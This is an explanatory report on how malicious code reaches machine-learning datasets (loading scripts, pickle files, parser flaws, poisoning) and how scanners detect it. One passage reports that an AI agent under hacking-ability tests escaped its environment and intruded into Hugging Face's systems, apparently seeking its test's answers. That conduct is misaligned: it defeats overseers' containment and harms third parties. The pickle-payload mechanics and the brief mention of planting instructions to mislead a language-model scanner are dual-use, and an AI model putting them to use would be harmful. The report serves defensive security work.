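# Malicious code in shared machine-learning datasets: how it works, how it is screened for, and what providers warrant

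## What a shared dataset contains and how it can do harm

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as sentences, photographs or rows of measurements, from which a program called a model learns to perform a task. Most people who train models download at least some of their examples from collections that strangers have put online, which carries a risk similar to downloading other people's code. Some of the files may contain malicious code, which is written to steal, spy, destroy or take control, and the machines they are downloaded to hold passwords and private records and have expensive hardware.

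In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues counted 174,226 datasets on Hugging Face, the biggest platform for sharing models, and 355,251 on Kaggle, a site best known for data-science competitions, as of July 2024. Almost anyone can upload a dataset. Hugging Face requires an account, after which a new dataset is "just a drag and drop away", according to its *Uploading datasets* page.

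Sharing a dataset involves three parties. The provider is the person or organisation that supplies the dataset, the host is the platform that stores and distributes it, and the dataset user is whoever downloads or licenses it. The payload is the part of a file or text that does harm when a program runs it, reads it or learns from it. It can harm the host as well as the dataset user, because the host also opens the files, usually before the user does.

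### The parts of a repository

On Hugging Face a dataset lives in a repository, a folder that keeps every earlier version of its files. The simplest kind, in Hugging Face's *Structure your repository*, has two data files, train.csv and test.csv, plus a text file with the name README.md. Bigger repositories hold some mixture of the following:

- Data files. CSV and JSON are plain text. A CSV file is a table with commas between the values, and a JSON file holds named fields and lists that can nest inside each other. Parquet stores a table column by column in compressed binary form, and Hugging Face recommends it for most datasets. HDF5 is a binary container for large numerical arrays, common in scientific work. Images, recordings and PDFs mostly sit there as ordinary files.
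- Archives. Providers can compress files with ZIP, GZIP and several similar tools. Large image collections often come as TAR archives, each a bundle of many small files.
- A description page. The host turns README.md, the "dataset card", into the dataset's main web page.
- Configuration. The card can open with a block of settings in YAML, a simple notation for names and values. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* lists the licence, language and tags among these settings, along with options for the data files.
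- Code. As late as July 2025, Hugging Face's *Build and load* listed an optional script for datasets that needed code to read their files. The current version of Hugging Face's *Build and load* has dropped it from the list.

The configuration block at the top of a dataset's description page deserves suspicion because programs act on it, unlike the rest of the page, which is for people to read. A provider can use the block to choose which files go into the training and test portions of the data, either by exact name or by a pattern that matches many names.

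A provider can also store files in formats that are not on the supported list. Hugging Face warns only that its platform may not recognise them, so the preview may fail. The files stay in the repository, and anyone with the address can download them.

### From the provider to the training run

Suppose a provider has collected 50,000 product reviews and saved them in two CSV files. The provider creates a repository and uploads the files through the web page, Hugging Face's client library or Git, the version-control tool programmers use for source code. The host scans the repository for malware, renders the card and reads the YAML block.

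Every public dataset has a page where visitors can browse its rows, and the host prepares that page in advance. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes a queue of jobs and a set of workers, which are programs on the host's own machines that run those jobs. One job lists the portions of the dataset. Another reads the first 100 rows of each portion. A third downloads the dataset, converts it to Parquet and publishes the converted copy. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, this job converts only the first 5 gigabytes of datasets that are not already in Parquet. If the dataset contains images or audio, the workers also write files to local storage, according to the viewer's *DEVELOPER GUIDE*. The results go into a database, and the page shows visitors what is stored there.

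The host's software automatically parses the reviews several times before the first user looks at them.

The user then typically calls load_dataset(), the main function of Hugging Face's Datasets library. It downloads the files and unpacks any archives. The download folder is in the user's home directory by default, according to Hugging Face's *Cache management*. The library uses the file extensions to pick a "builder", a component that can read that format, and the builder parses the reviews into rows and typed columns. The library then writes the data to disk again as an Arrow table, a format that programs can use in memory without further conversion. Other users skip this library and open the files with general data tools such as Pandas, Polars or DuckDB, which have their own parsers.

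The training pipeline comes last. Hugging Face's *Load* shows the usual arrangement, in which the library passes the rows to a DataLoader. This component of the training software PyTorch feeds examples to the model and can split the work among several processes. The pipeline breaks each review into tokens (numbered fragments of words) and adjusts the model to predict them better.

The library checks that the number of portions, the number of examples and the list of files are as expected. It can also compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the contents change, but Hugging Face leaves this comparison off by default. Even when a user turns it on, a match only shows that the file is the one the provider described, so a malicious file would pass if the provider recorded its checksum correctly.

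### When the harm happens

A dataset can run malicious code when it is loaded. Some datasets come with a loading script, a program that downloads and prepares the data on the user's machine. At the time of the study by Zhao and colleagues, load_dataset() ran such scripts by default. A script could fetch weather records, as the dataset's card describes, and also send the user's saved browser passwords to a distant server. The user would see only the weather records and have no reason to look further. Files in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, create the same danger because opening one can call functions that the file's maker chose.

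A malicious dataset harms the person who uses it and any employer whose credentials are on that person's machine. The attacker needs an account that users trust, and Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to get one. The attacker can use leaked access tokens to publish from a reputable account, or register an abandoned name that once belonged to a respected organisation. Their detection tool monitored 176,000 datasets for more than three months and found nine malicious loading scripts, about one for every 20,000 datasets. That is rare, but the count leaves out any malicious code the tool could not recognise, and the total includes datasets with no script, which lowers the rate.

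A data file with no script can still do damage when it is parsed, if the program that reads it has a flaw or a feature that its makers did not expect a stranger to use. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its processing workers, and that the intruder used this access to collect credentials and enter several internal clusters.

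The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. It had escaped its test environment, and Hugging Face believes it was looking for the solutions to its own test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which names two steps. An HDF5 file caused the worker to return the contents of its own local files, including secrets and source code, and then a template in the dataset's configuration ran commands. (The first disclosure had described the opening step differently, as a loader that ran remote code.)

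This dataset attacked the host itself, so it worked without anyone downloading it. The attacker needed only the ability to submit a dataset and a weakness in the software that would open it. Finding such a weakness is harder than anything an attack through a loading script requires, but the attacker also stands to gain more, because a host's workers are close to the systems that every other provider and user depends on.

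**When someone runs a stored file.** A repository also provides free storage at a web address that security software tends to trust. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a case from late 2025 in which phone owners installed an app called TrustBastion, probably after an advertisement told them that their phones had a virus. The app demanded an update, which came from a dataset repository on Hugging Face. The update was actually a remote-access trojan, a program that let the attackers watch the screen, imitate the login pages of payment services and capture the code that unlocks the phone.

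The repository was a dataset only in name, and the attack did not involve a loading library or parser. The attackers needed an account and a convincing lie, and their victims had most likely never heard of machine-learning datasets. To evade scanners that look for known files, the attackers kept rebuilding the app with small variations, adding more than 6,000 revisions to the repository in about 29 days. The repository disappeared at the end of December, and a second one soon replaced it. Hugging Face removed the datasets after Bitdefender contacted the company.

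A research collection of malware samples raises a milder version of the same problem. When load_dataset() unpacks an archive of them, it writes the samples to the user's disk, where they do nothing unless someone opens one by mistake.

**After training.** In data poisoning, an attacker places examples in a dataset so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a collection of programming questions might include answers that always switch off a security check. The model learns to do the same in the code it writes for people months later. This harms those people and the dataset user who put the model into service, and they may never trace the harm to a particular file.

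This route needs no software flaw and sometimes no account with the host. In guidance issued with American, British and New Zealand agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points to datasets such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M, which link to material on other people's websites. Some of those websites' domain names have expired, and whoever buys them controls what later users of the dataset download from them. The agencies estimate that enough control for effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. That money buys control over part of the data, but the estimates do not show how reliably an attacker could then make a model write a specific kind of harmful code.

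### Why malware in a text column does nothing by itself

If one column of a Parquet file contains the complete source code of ransomware, with one program per row, that column is no more dangerous to a user who loads the file than a column of any other text.

Reading the file does not run ransomware stored in the column, because the reading program handles it only as text. The program decompresses a block of the file, works out how long each value is, copies that many bytes into memory and labels them as text. It never passes the text to a Python interpreter, to a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) or to the part of the operating system that starts programs. Training does not do so either, since it only turns the text into numbers that the model learns to predict. To run the ransomware, a person or another program would have to extract the text, save it, compile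 it if the language requires that, and start it. A pipeline that runs code samples to see whether they work would take those steps, so its operator has to treat the same column as dangerous.

File formats differ in whether they can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Zhao and colleagues class JSON as safe from code injection because it can represent only basic values and structures, not code. A pickle file, by contrast, contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, a process called deserialization, and those instructions can include function calls. Loading a malicious pickle file therefore runs the payload, without anyone having to copy it out of a text field.

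Parquet belongs near the JSON end, although software that reads it has had security flaws. In November 2023 the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Arrow, warned that versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 of PyArrow, Arrow's Python package, could run an attacker's code when reading a malicious Parquet file. Version 14.0.1 fixed this. Apache later reported a similar flaw in Arrow's package for the R language.

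A newer case shows that a payload can sit in the metadata of a file that looks like a plain table. Ray is a system for spreading AI computations over many machines. Its data component added some column types to PyArrow, and each such column carries a few bytes of metadata. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41486 Detail*, Ray passed those bytes to a loader related to pickle. A malicious file could therefore run code while the program was still working out what columns the table had, before it read any rows. Searching the text of every row would not have found the payload. Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.55.0.

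Whether a Parquet file is safe therefore depends on both the file and the software that reads it, including the version. It is reasonable to assume the file is safe if that software is up to date and has no known flaws. A host that opens every file it receives relies on this assumption for thousands of files from unknown people.

### Promises about what the files contain

When a payload gets past technical checks, who bears the loss depends largely on what the provider has promised. A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true, for instance that the files contain no malware, with a remedy if it turns out to be false. A disclaimer is a contract term by which the provider declines to make such a promise. A certification is a provider's formal statement that its data meets a stated condition.

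The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise dataset users to "strongly consider" requiring a certification that data is free from known compromised material. They also want curators, the people who assemble a dataset, to certify to the best of their ability that it held nothing malicious when they published it. Both requests are narrowly worded, and the limit to the time of publication matters a great deal for a dataset that consists of web addresses. A curator could certify such a list in good faith in January, a stranger could buy one of its expired domains in March, and a user who downloads the material in April would receive the stranger's files under a certificate that was accurate when the curator signed it.

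## Code that runs when a dataset is loaded

Until July 2025, Hugging Face's Datasets library could run a provider's loading script on the user's computer. These scripts existed because research datasets come in many layouts, and someone has to write the code that converts each one into a table.

### Why datasets came with programs

According to Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script*, a provider needed a script when the library could not read the files' format or when the data required complicated preparation. The script could also download data from any website, so providers could share a dataset without copying it to Hugging Face, which helped if they had no right to redistribute it. In the forum thread *How to tweak a dataset without a loading script?*, one user complained that the data for most datasets with a script was stored elsewhere.

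At first, scripts were the normal case. Hugging Face's *Loading a Dataset* dates from a time when the platform listed 656 datasets, and the library then had built-in readers only for plain text, CSV, JSON and pickled tables from the data tool pandas. It had to fetch a script for everything else. The guide's example is SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. When a user asked load_dataset() for SQuAD, the library took these steps:

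1. It downloaded SQuAD's script from Hugging Face's GitHub repository or an Amazon storage bucket, unless the user already had a copy.
2. It imported the script. In Python, importing a file runs every statement that is not inside a function, so the provider's code could start work before the library had asked it for any data.
3. It called the script's functions. One described the columns. Another downloaded the data from SQuAD's original website and sorted the files into a training part and a validation part. A third read the files and passed back the examples one at a time.
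4. It saved the examples on the user's disk as Arrow tables and returned them, 87,599 for training and 10,570 for validation.

The script ran inside the user's Python process with the user's permissions, and nothing in these steps restricted it to handling data. SQuAD's script only needed to fetch and read a couple of JSON files, but it could open anything else the user's account could, including saved access tokens and the private keys used to log in to other machines. It could also start other programs and contact any server within reach. If the user was working as administrator, which is common inside containers, the script had administrator permissions too.

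The risk was modest for SQuAD because its script came from a place that Hugging Face controlled. But anyone with an account could publish a dataset, and Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* explains that if the repository contained a script, the library downloaded and ran it. These scripts ran with the same permissions as SQuAD's.

### From a warning to removal

Hugging Face had the same problem as its users, because it had to run a dataset's script to show a preview of the data. Some time after 21 October 2023, someone writing for the company explained in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* that it had disabled the viewer for datasets with a script "because some people were abusing it". To get a preview, providers had to remove the script and upload their data in a supported format.

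Version 2.16.0 of the library, released on 22 December 2023 according to the release list in Hugging Face's *datasets 5.2.0* (2026), added a trust_remote_code option to load_dataset(). Scripts still ran by default. The release notes, Hugging Face's *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, describe a warning that told users about the custom code and where to inspect it. Users could stop the warning by setting the option to True. They could also disable all scripts with an environment variable, which applies to every program they start from the same session.

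In the same release, the library also began downloading a Parquet copy of a dataset instead of running its script, if Hugging Face had already converted it. This worked for most of the old datasets, and it probably protected more people than the warning did because users didn't have to do anything. But Hugging Face still had to run the script to produce the Parquet copy, so part of the risk moved from users' machines to the company's servers.

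Hugging Face had said that the next major version of its datasets library would require users to pass `trust_remote_code=True` to load a dataset with a loading script. It introduced the requirement sooner, in version 2.20.0, released on 13 June 2024 (Hugging Face, *Recent Releases of datasets*). Later that month, one of the library's maintainers marked scripts as "legacy" in parts of the documentation because the team would build no new features for them (lhoestq, 2024, *less script docs*).

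Version 4.0.0 was released on 9 July 2025, about a year and a half after the first warning, and removed both scripts and the option. The change applied to the software that users install. After the July 2026 intrusion, trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* pointed out that the removal does not show what the host's own servers would still run.

### What broke

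CoNLL-2003 was one of the datasets that stopped loading. It is a collection of news text, used in many tutorials, in which annotators have labelled the names of people, places and organisations. Users who copied the usual line of code now got an error stating that the library no longer supported dataset scripts but had found conll2003.py. The fixes suggested in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* were to load lhoestq/conll2003, a copy of the dataset without a script, or to go back to an older version of the library.

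A reply in another thread, *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)*, recommended the same converted copy. This copy is safer, but it changes whom the user relies on. The prefix "lhoestq/" names an account, so the library fetches a different repository, which that account's owner controls. In this case the owner was a maintainer of the library. A malicious copy under another account could not bring a loading script with it, but it could contain altered data.

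Users who go back to an older version of the library miss any later security fixes. Downgrading to version 3.6.0, the last before script support was removed, does not bring back silent execution, because that version still refuses scripts unless the user passes True. According to a reply in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, some users might also need an older version of a companion package.

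The person who started that thread had written their own loading class and could no longer use it through load_dataset(), though building the dataset locally with the class apparently still worked. The fix was usually simple but tedious for providers, who could run the script one last time and upload the result as Parquet. Hugging Face had a command-line tool for the conversion. Datasets that providers no longer maintained were harder to fix, because someone else had to notice the problem and offer a converted version.

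### How a pickle file runs code

Loading a dataset that has no script can still run code if the dataset contains a pickle file, because the file's instructions for rebuilding an object can include function calls. A small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions in order. This design lets pickle store nearly any Python object, including those whose types other libraries define.

Zhou, in *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, took apart a harmless pickle of the kind that language software uses to number its vocabulary. The finished object is a dictionary with a single entry, "sym2idx". Under that entry is a second dictionary, an ordered one, which gives the number 0 to an end-of-sentence marker and 1 to the word "the". The interpreter works with a stack, a pile on which it puts values and from which it takes them again:

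1. It reads the version of the pickle format, which is 3.
2. It puts an empty dictionary on the stack, and the text "sym2idx" on top of that.
3. It reads an instruction, GLOBAL, that names OrderedDict in Python's module "collections". It imports the module, finds OrderedDict there and puts it on the stack.
4. It adds an empty list of arguments.
5. It reads the instruction REDUCE, takes the arguments and OrderedDict off the stack, calls OrderedDict with those arguments, and puts the result on the stack. The result is a new, empty ordered dictionary.
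6. It adds the two vocabulary entries with their numbers and moves them into the ordered dictionary.
7. It files the ordered dictionary under "sym2idx" in the first one, stops, and returns the finished object.

(Between these steps the interpreter also saves some values in numbered slots, so that later instructions can reuse them.)

Steps 3 and 5 are dangerous because the interpreter would look up a function that deletes files or starts another program the same way it looks up OrderedDict, and call it with whatever arguments the file supplied. An attacker does not have to write the instructions by hand, because Python lets the author of a class define a method, \_\_reduce\_\_, that specifies which function pickle should call to rebuild the object and with what arguments. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a model file on Hugging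 Face that appeared to use this method to give a remote server control of any machine that loaded it. The interpreter processes a pickle of training data the same way as a pickle of a model.

Checking the object after loading is too late, because the interpreter has already made the call. The file can still return a valid vocabulary, so the user may notice nothing. A program can instead restrict step 3 by replacing the part of the interpreter that looks up names with one that accepts only a short list of approved functions, such as OrderedDict, and stops at anything else. This works well for files with predictable contents but badly for files full of unusual objects, which are the main reason to choose pickle.

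### Pickle inside data files

Datasets have long been distributed as pickle files, although most public discussion of the format concerns models. The Python edition of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny labelled photographs on which many students train their first image model, consists of pickle files. Hugging Face's early library had a built-in reader for pickled pandas tables, so a file could run code when loaded, without any custom script. Hugging Face's current loading guide no longer lists pickled tables among its formats.

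Array files can also run code when loaded, though the risk is less obvious. NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical work, saves an array of ordinary numbers as a short header followed by the raw values, and reading such a file does not call any function specified in it. But an array can also hold arbitrary Python objects, such as lists of different lengths, and NumPy stores these as a pickle in a file with the same .npy extension. Since version 1.16.3, released in 2019, NumPy's load function has refused to read these object arrays unless the caller sets allow_pickle=True. The error message includes the name of the setting, so a user in a hurry can easily override the refusal.

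An image collection in the WebDataset format is a TAR archive in which one example may consist of a photograph, a caption and a file of labels. Each file's extension determines how a decoder opens it. The WebDataset package has included decoders for pickle extensions, so an archive of photographs can contain a file that calls functions when it is decoded. Version 2.20.0 of Hugging Face's library, which turned loading scripts off by default, also added support for .pth files, the pickle-based format in which PyTorch saves its arrays. Whether such a file is safe to open depends on the loading mode. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only approved functions.

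Researchers often cache a processed dataset as a pickle so that their next run starts faster. This is reasonable if only they open the file, but caches tend to end up in shared folders and public repositories. Hugging Face's library avoids the problem by storing its own cached tables in Arrow format.

### What a user agrees to

Both trust_remote_code and allow_pickle are based on the idea that users may run a stranger's code if they have agreed to it. This is better than running the code without asking. After June 2024, someone who tried an unfamiliar dataset out of curiosity would at least find out that it contained a program, and an attacker had to get past one more step. Any further protection depends on what users knew when they agreed, and often they knew very little.

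Hugging Face's *Load a dataset from the Hub* told users that the platform scans all files for malware but that they should still review a script and its authors. Few people who want a table of film reviews are equipped to do this. A script that steals tokens can look much like one that downloads data, since both open files and contact servers. The same page then showed how to load C4, a large collection of web text, in three lines of sample code that each contained trust_remote_code=True, even though one of them only listed the names of the dataset's subsets. Readers of examples like this learned to type the option as part of the command. The original warning had encouraged the same habit, because setting the option also made the message go away.

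The option was also all or nothing, so a user could not allow a script to download from one website while blocking its access to private files.

Sometimes the code ran on people's machines without their agreement. Optimum, another Hugging Face library, set trust_remote_code to True by default in a component that prepares text data until *Modify token classification processor default dataset args* (echarlaix, 2024) reversed this on 2 September 2024, nearly three months after the main library had stopped enabling it by default. A change to a public demonstration app, *trust_remote_code=true when loading private dataset*, wrote the permission into a function that accepts the name of any dataset. The developer presumably trusted the one dataset the app normally used, but the permission would also have applied to any other dataset passed to that function and to every later version of the first.

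In its introduction to version 3.5.0, Hugging Face's *HuggingFace community-driven open-source library of datasets* asked users to check scripts beforehand and to "pin the revision", that is, to name the exact version of the repository to download. Pinning stops a provider, or someone who has stolen the provider's password, from replacing the script after the user has read it. But files that the script downloads from elsewhere can still change. If a pinned script fetches a pickle file from a website and opens it, whoever controls the website can change the code that runs.

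Removing the option was the right decision for a library with so many inexperienced users, even though it took a useful tool from the people who did read the scripts.

### What plain formats give up

Most of the burden falls on providers. Those who used to publish a short script and a web address now have to convert the data and upload the result, which may take a lot of storage and requires the right to redistribute the data. load_dataset() still accepts web addresses of files in supported formats, so if the original website hosts the data in one of those formats, users can download it from there.

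Scripts could also take options from the user. The one for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, let users pick a test by name or supply a different download address. Users can still choose among existing files through the YAML settings at the top of the dataset card, since this needs no code. Nothing similar replaces a script that computed a new version of the data on request, so the provider must prepare every version in advance or leave the computation to the user. The provider must also break custom Python objects into the numbers, text, lists and nested records that formats like Parquet store.

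Researchers also lose information when a Parquet file replaces a loading script. The script showed how the provider turned the raw files into the finished table, while the Parquet file contains only the table. Providers can still publish the conversion program beside the data, but the library no longer runs it, so people are unlikely to notice if the program and the data no longer match.

In return, loading a table no longer requires running the provider's program. The user still depends on the reading software and on the features of the format. For example, Heber (2026), who directs the organisation behind HDF5, traced part of the July 2026 intrusion to that format's ability to refer to data outside the file.

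Users who need custom code can pass any Python function to from_generator in the current library to build a dataset. That function can do anything a loading script could, but the user has to write or copy it, and load_dataset() will not fetch it from a stranger's repository. People can still paste in code without reading it, though the code is at least visible to them when they do.

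## Inspecting loading scripts and stored objects before they run

Hosts and careful users rely on static analysis to catch malicious loading scripts and pickles before anyone loads them. Static analysis examines code for dangerous behaviour without running it. It works well on code that does something obviously wrong, but less well on harmless code that uses powerful functions, which is common in research files.

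### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Scanners use some or all of these steps:

1. Extract the code. A loading script is already readable text. For a pickle, Python's pickletools module can print the instructions without carrying them out.
2. List the functions that the code can call. In a script, these appear in import lines and function calls. In a pickle, they are the names that the import instructions look up.
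3. Compare the functions with a list. A forbidden list contains functions known to be dangerous, and any match raises an alarm. An allowed list contains functions known to be harmless, and anything missing from it raises an alarm.
4. Follow the data. Taint analysis marks some values as "sources", such as private information or text from a stranger, and some calls as "sinks", such as sending data to a server or running a command. It then traces whether anything from a source can reach a sink.

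Suppose a loading script downloads a table of temperatures from a weather service and splits it into rows. A scanner that only checks the script's calls against a forbidden list would report the script if the list includes urllib.request, which contacts websites. Taint analysis would clear it because the network call receives only the weather service's fixed address, and the downloaded text goes only into the table.

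A real script on Hugging Face, in the dataset Yash2998db/stan_small, fails the same inspection. Zhao and colleagues found that it calls subprocess, which starts other programs, in a method that runs when the library sets up the dataset. Subprocess is also on their forbidden list, but the command that the script passes to it is stronger evidence, because nothing the command does is needed to load a table. The command collects a description of the operating system and a list of running programs, then sends both to a remote server along with the user's name.

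Taint analysis that traces Python variables would not reveal the private information being sent out in this example, because the whole command is one fixed piece of text. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a search for text patterns typical of malicious commands.

### What MalHug found

Zhao and colleagues' tool, MalHug, takes a script through all four steps and then runs the pattern search. Its forbidden list, which draws on the rules of two existing code checkers, covers functions that run text as code, start programs, contact servers, read system information or encrypt data. When a script matches, MalHug maps the order in which the script's statements can run and the data that passes between them. It then applies separate taint rules for each kind of attack. For example, data passing from the computer's environment variables, which often hold access keys, to a network call suggests theft.

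Model files need more preparation. MalHug unpacks the file, prints the pickle's instructions and looks for six kinds of instruction that can import or call something. If it finds any, it uses Fickling, a free tool from the security company Trail of Bits, to reconstruct the equivalent Python code. It also decompiles Lambda layers, pieces of custom code inside models made with the Keras library.

MalHug ran on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. The datasets and models came to 179.4 terabytes.

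| What MalHug examined | Number | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 176,386 | 9 | 1 in 19,600 |
| Datasets with a loading script | 6,578 | 9 | 1 in 730 |
| Model repositories | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |

The relevant rate for someone about to run a loading script is 1 in 730. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only nine cases, but the rate is far from negligible.

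The study describes two of the nine scripts in detail, the one that reported its users' running programs and one in the dataset Besthpz/best. The second script closed the Chrome browser, decrypted the user's saved passwords and cookies, sent them to a remote server and packed them into a password-protected ZIP file. Some of the 100 malicious scripts and models were researchers' experiments that did no direct harm rather than real attacks.

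The forbidden list alone would have been nearly useless. It matched 679 function calls in the dataset scripts, but 456 of them were to getattr, which fetches part of an object by name. Zhao and colleagues looked at how the scripts and models used getattr and found no malicious uses.

The study compares MalHug with five other tools, including Fickling, picklescan and ModelScan. MalHug was the only one that could examine dataset scripts. The study compared the tools' features but did not test their accuracy, because there was no reliable collection of known malicious files to test on. MalHug could not open repositories with restricted access, and its list of dangerous functions was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had not found models with code disguised to defeat static analysis, but they could not rule them out. A script that downloads its payload from elsewhere is also a problem for any static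 tool, because the payload is not in the file.

Hugging Face's library no longer runs dataset scripts, so the closest parallel is the custom Python code that some models need. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examined about 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. They started from the files that a library imports when it loads a model, and followed the calls from there to find which other files could run. Repositories contain many old utilities that never run during loading, and counting flaws in those would exaggerate the danger. One of their tools, YARA, searches for patterns typical of malicious payloads. Three others, Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep, mainly look for careless code, such as outdated cryptography, so a high count from them would show that a repository is badly written, not that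 it is malicious.

### The scanners that Hugging Face displays

Pickle files are still common, and Hugging Face scans them on upload. According to its *Pickle Scanning* page, the scan lists each file's imports beside it and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user. The scan uses picklescan, an open-source tool that relies mainly on a blocklist but also flags some functions it does not recognise.

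Hugging Face also displays verdicts from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI makes ModelScan, a free scanner that uses a blocklist and reads several formats besides pickle, but the verdicts shown on Hugging Face come from its commercial product, Guardian. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes Guardian as scanning the files of public repositories, while its page on JFrog mentions only model files. A pickle in a dataset repository may therefore get fewer checks than the same pickle in a model repository.

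The two companies disagree about what a scanner should report. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) explains that Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make a payload look innocent. By 1 April 2025, Guardian had reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Most of these are very unlikely to be attacks, because Zhao and colleagues found only 91 malicious models in about half as many repositories as Guardian had scanned.

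JFrog (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to work out what the code does. Its example is a harmless file for a YOLO image-recognition model, which other scanners marked as unsafe because it calls getattr. The file uses getattr only to fetch the method that runs one part of the model. Using it to fetch the operating system's command runner would be alarming. JFrog's scanner therefore decompiles the embedded code and checks how it uses each function.

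The difference can be smaller in practice. JFrog criticised other scanners for flagging every model with a Lambda layer, although many Lambda layers are harmless. Later that year, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reported that JFrog's own scanner labelled models with harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe", a stronger warning than Protect AI gave the same files. But Protect AI was the only scanner to catch one of the study's malicious test files, so showing results from several scanners has some value.

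### How often scanners are wrong

A scanner can miss a malicious file or flag a harmless one (a false positive). The best evidence on both errors comes from *PickleBall*'s collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), because several groups have tested tools on it. The table takes the result for PyTorch's restricted loader from *PickleBall* and the figures for the other tools from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026). All the files are models, and I know of no comparable test on pickled datasets.

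| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 9 | 16 |
| picklescan | Mainly a forbidden list | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other rules | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Allowed list | 82 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowed list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowed list for each library | 0 | 51 |
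| ModelShield | Runs the file and watches it | 37 | 0 |

Fickling's result looks absurd, and Ali and Case attribute it to files that Fickling could not parse. Results for both Fickling and ModelScan vary widely between tests. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, tested ModelScan on nearly the same collection and found that it flagged every harmless file, rather than 16. They counted any reported issue as a detection, which may explain part of the gap. Anyone who quotes a single accuracy figure for one of these tools should also give the version, the settings and the rule for turning its output into a yes or no.

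Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, used a larger set of 1,051 files and kept a separate count of those a scanner could not analyse. ModelScan failed to analyse about a fifth of the files. Among the rest, it missed 8.4% of the malicious files and flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones. Picklescan could read nearly all the files and missed none of the malicious ones it read, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones.

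Scanners do worse on malicious files that people have recently uploaded. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models that appeared on three platforms between March and May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these, picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. One of the 41 gave a remote server control of the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. Scanners usually missed a file because they could not open its packaging or because their lists did not include the function the attacker used.

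These percentages probably make ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, look better than it is, because the 41 files were ones it had already found. In a separate check on 10,000 models, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners and inspected every alarm by hand. Eight of the flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had flagged five of them.

### Why most alarms are false

The same check produced 565 alarms, of which 557 were false. False alarms outnumber real ones mostly because malicious files are rare. If 1 file in 7,800 is malicious, the rate that Zhao and colleagues found for models, a host that scans a million files will have about 128 malicious ones. A scanner that catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless files will raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 390 will be real. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.7% would improve this to about 1 in 55.

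JFrog calculated that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning on Hugging Face were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but independent researchers have found much the same. Qin and colleagues found pickle-scan results for 8,859 files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face labelled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 unsafe files and found nothing malicious. Users are likely to stop reading the warnings if they see them on a third of all pickles and learn that even the most serious ones are usually wrong.

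### Looking at what the code does

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, is designed to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses each function. It imitates Python's pickle interpreter but puts a placeholder wherever the real interpreter would import or call something risky. It then discards the routine steps from its record and uses a language model to assess whether the rest look like an attack. For one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two: the file imported eval, a function that runs text as code, and applied it to text supplied by the attacker.

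DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the researchers' test and flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones. It took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took a fraction of a second. The result depended heavily on the language model. With a different one, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all demonstrations that did things like print a message. An attacker could also plant instructions in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted such instructions in a preliminary test, but one test is not much evidence.

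Ohayon and colleagues tried a less demanding approach. Their software counts how often each kind of instruction appears in a pickle, and a classifier trained on labelled examples uses those counts to decide whether the file looks malicious. On their own collection of 727 files, the best version caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. When they applied it to Kellas and colleagues' collection without retraining, it passed only 60.8% of the harmless files. The classifier had apparently learned what was normal in one collection, which is a problem for a host that receives new kinds of files every day.

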